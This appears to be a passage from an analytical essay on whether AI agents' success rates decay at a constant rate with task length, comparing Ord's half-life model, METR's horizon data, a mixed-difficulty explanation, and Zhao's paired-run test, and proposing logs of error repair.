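Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

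2^(−t/h).

This gives an 80% horizon of h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322h. One would expect a constant rate if a task consisted of many parts and failing any of them failed the whole task. Ord therefore took it as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The proposal fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the proposal predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The proposal fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, that model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon is 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27.

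One possible explanation is that the chance of failing falls as the agent gets further into a task, perhaps because it recovers better later on. In February 2026 Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant rate and that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". (A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far.)

But the same figures could come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate. Suppose a third of the tasks at every task length are hard, with a half-life of 24 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 11 hours 36 minutes.

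| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 46% | 97% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 7% | 91% | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.02% | 75% | 50% |

This reproduces both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The agent's chance of failing stays constant within each task, but overall success drops quickly at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

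The same problem affects the comparison with people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed parts of a task, but adds that the curve might combine people of different abilities.

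Even a success curve for a single kind of task would not show whether an agent repairs its errors. An agent that makes an error in 1% of a task's minutes and never repairs any would have the same curve as one that makes errors in 10% of the minutes and repairs nine out of ten, because both leave an error unrepaired in 1% of the minutes. The curve also doesn't show the time the second agent spends on repairs, because its horizontal axis is the time a person would take to do the task.

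### Two runs of the same task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the shape METR fits can't show whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises within a task whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about a tenth. The paper also shows that running the same task more than once can distinguish between some of these possibilities.

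If the failure rate is constant within each task, two half-hour runs are exactly as risky as one hour-long run at the same difficulty. The chance that both half-hour runs succeed should then equal the success rate at one hour, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the failure rate rises during a task, the second half of an hour-long run is riskier than the first, so two short runs are safer than one long run. If it falls, the two short runs are riskier.

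Zhao applied this test to METR's public records, which cover tens of thousands of runs. No model showed a clearly falling rate in any of the analyses that he counts as formal evidence. For the five strongest models in the original release, pairs of runs started at different times pointed to a rising rate. The same was true for three of the five strongest models that he could test in this way in a later release with more tasks. But when he used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the results didn't point to a rising rate for any of the ten strongest models.

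These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked from the records, for instance that separate runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. A rising rate could also mean either that errors accumulate within a task or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though he says he checked the proofs himself. The test therefore removes the main statistical support for a falling rate but only tentatively supports a rising one.

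### What a log would have to record

To tell the two meanings apart, Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths, many times at each length, and planting errors in some of the runs. The experimenter then knows when each planted error occurred and can check whether the agent notices it. Sinha and colleagues used a simple version of this method when they altered totals. However, an agent may spot planted errors more easily than its own, because if a false belief caused its mistake, it may rely on the same belief when checking its work.

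Deciding whether present agents meet the conditions for correction would therefore also take logs of ordinary runs that record what the success rate leaves out. The logs would mark each error, the step at which the agent noticed it (if it did), whether the agent undid it, and how many extra steps that took. They would also have to mark every right action the agent undid by mistake, since Haiku's revisions show that such reversals can cancel out the repairs.

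Suppose such a log showed that an agent errs in 5% of its steps. It notices and undoes 80% of these errors, which takes six extra steps on average for each, and the other 20% ruin the task. The agent then makes 1 − 0.04 × 6 = 0.76 steps of progress per step taken, so a task of 100 steps takes about 132. Each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, so the chance of success is about 27%. If the agent still erred in 5% of its steps but undid 95% of these errors, again with six extra steps for each, the task would take about 140 steps and the chance of success would be about 70%.
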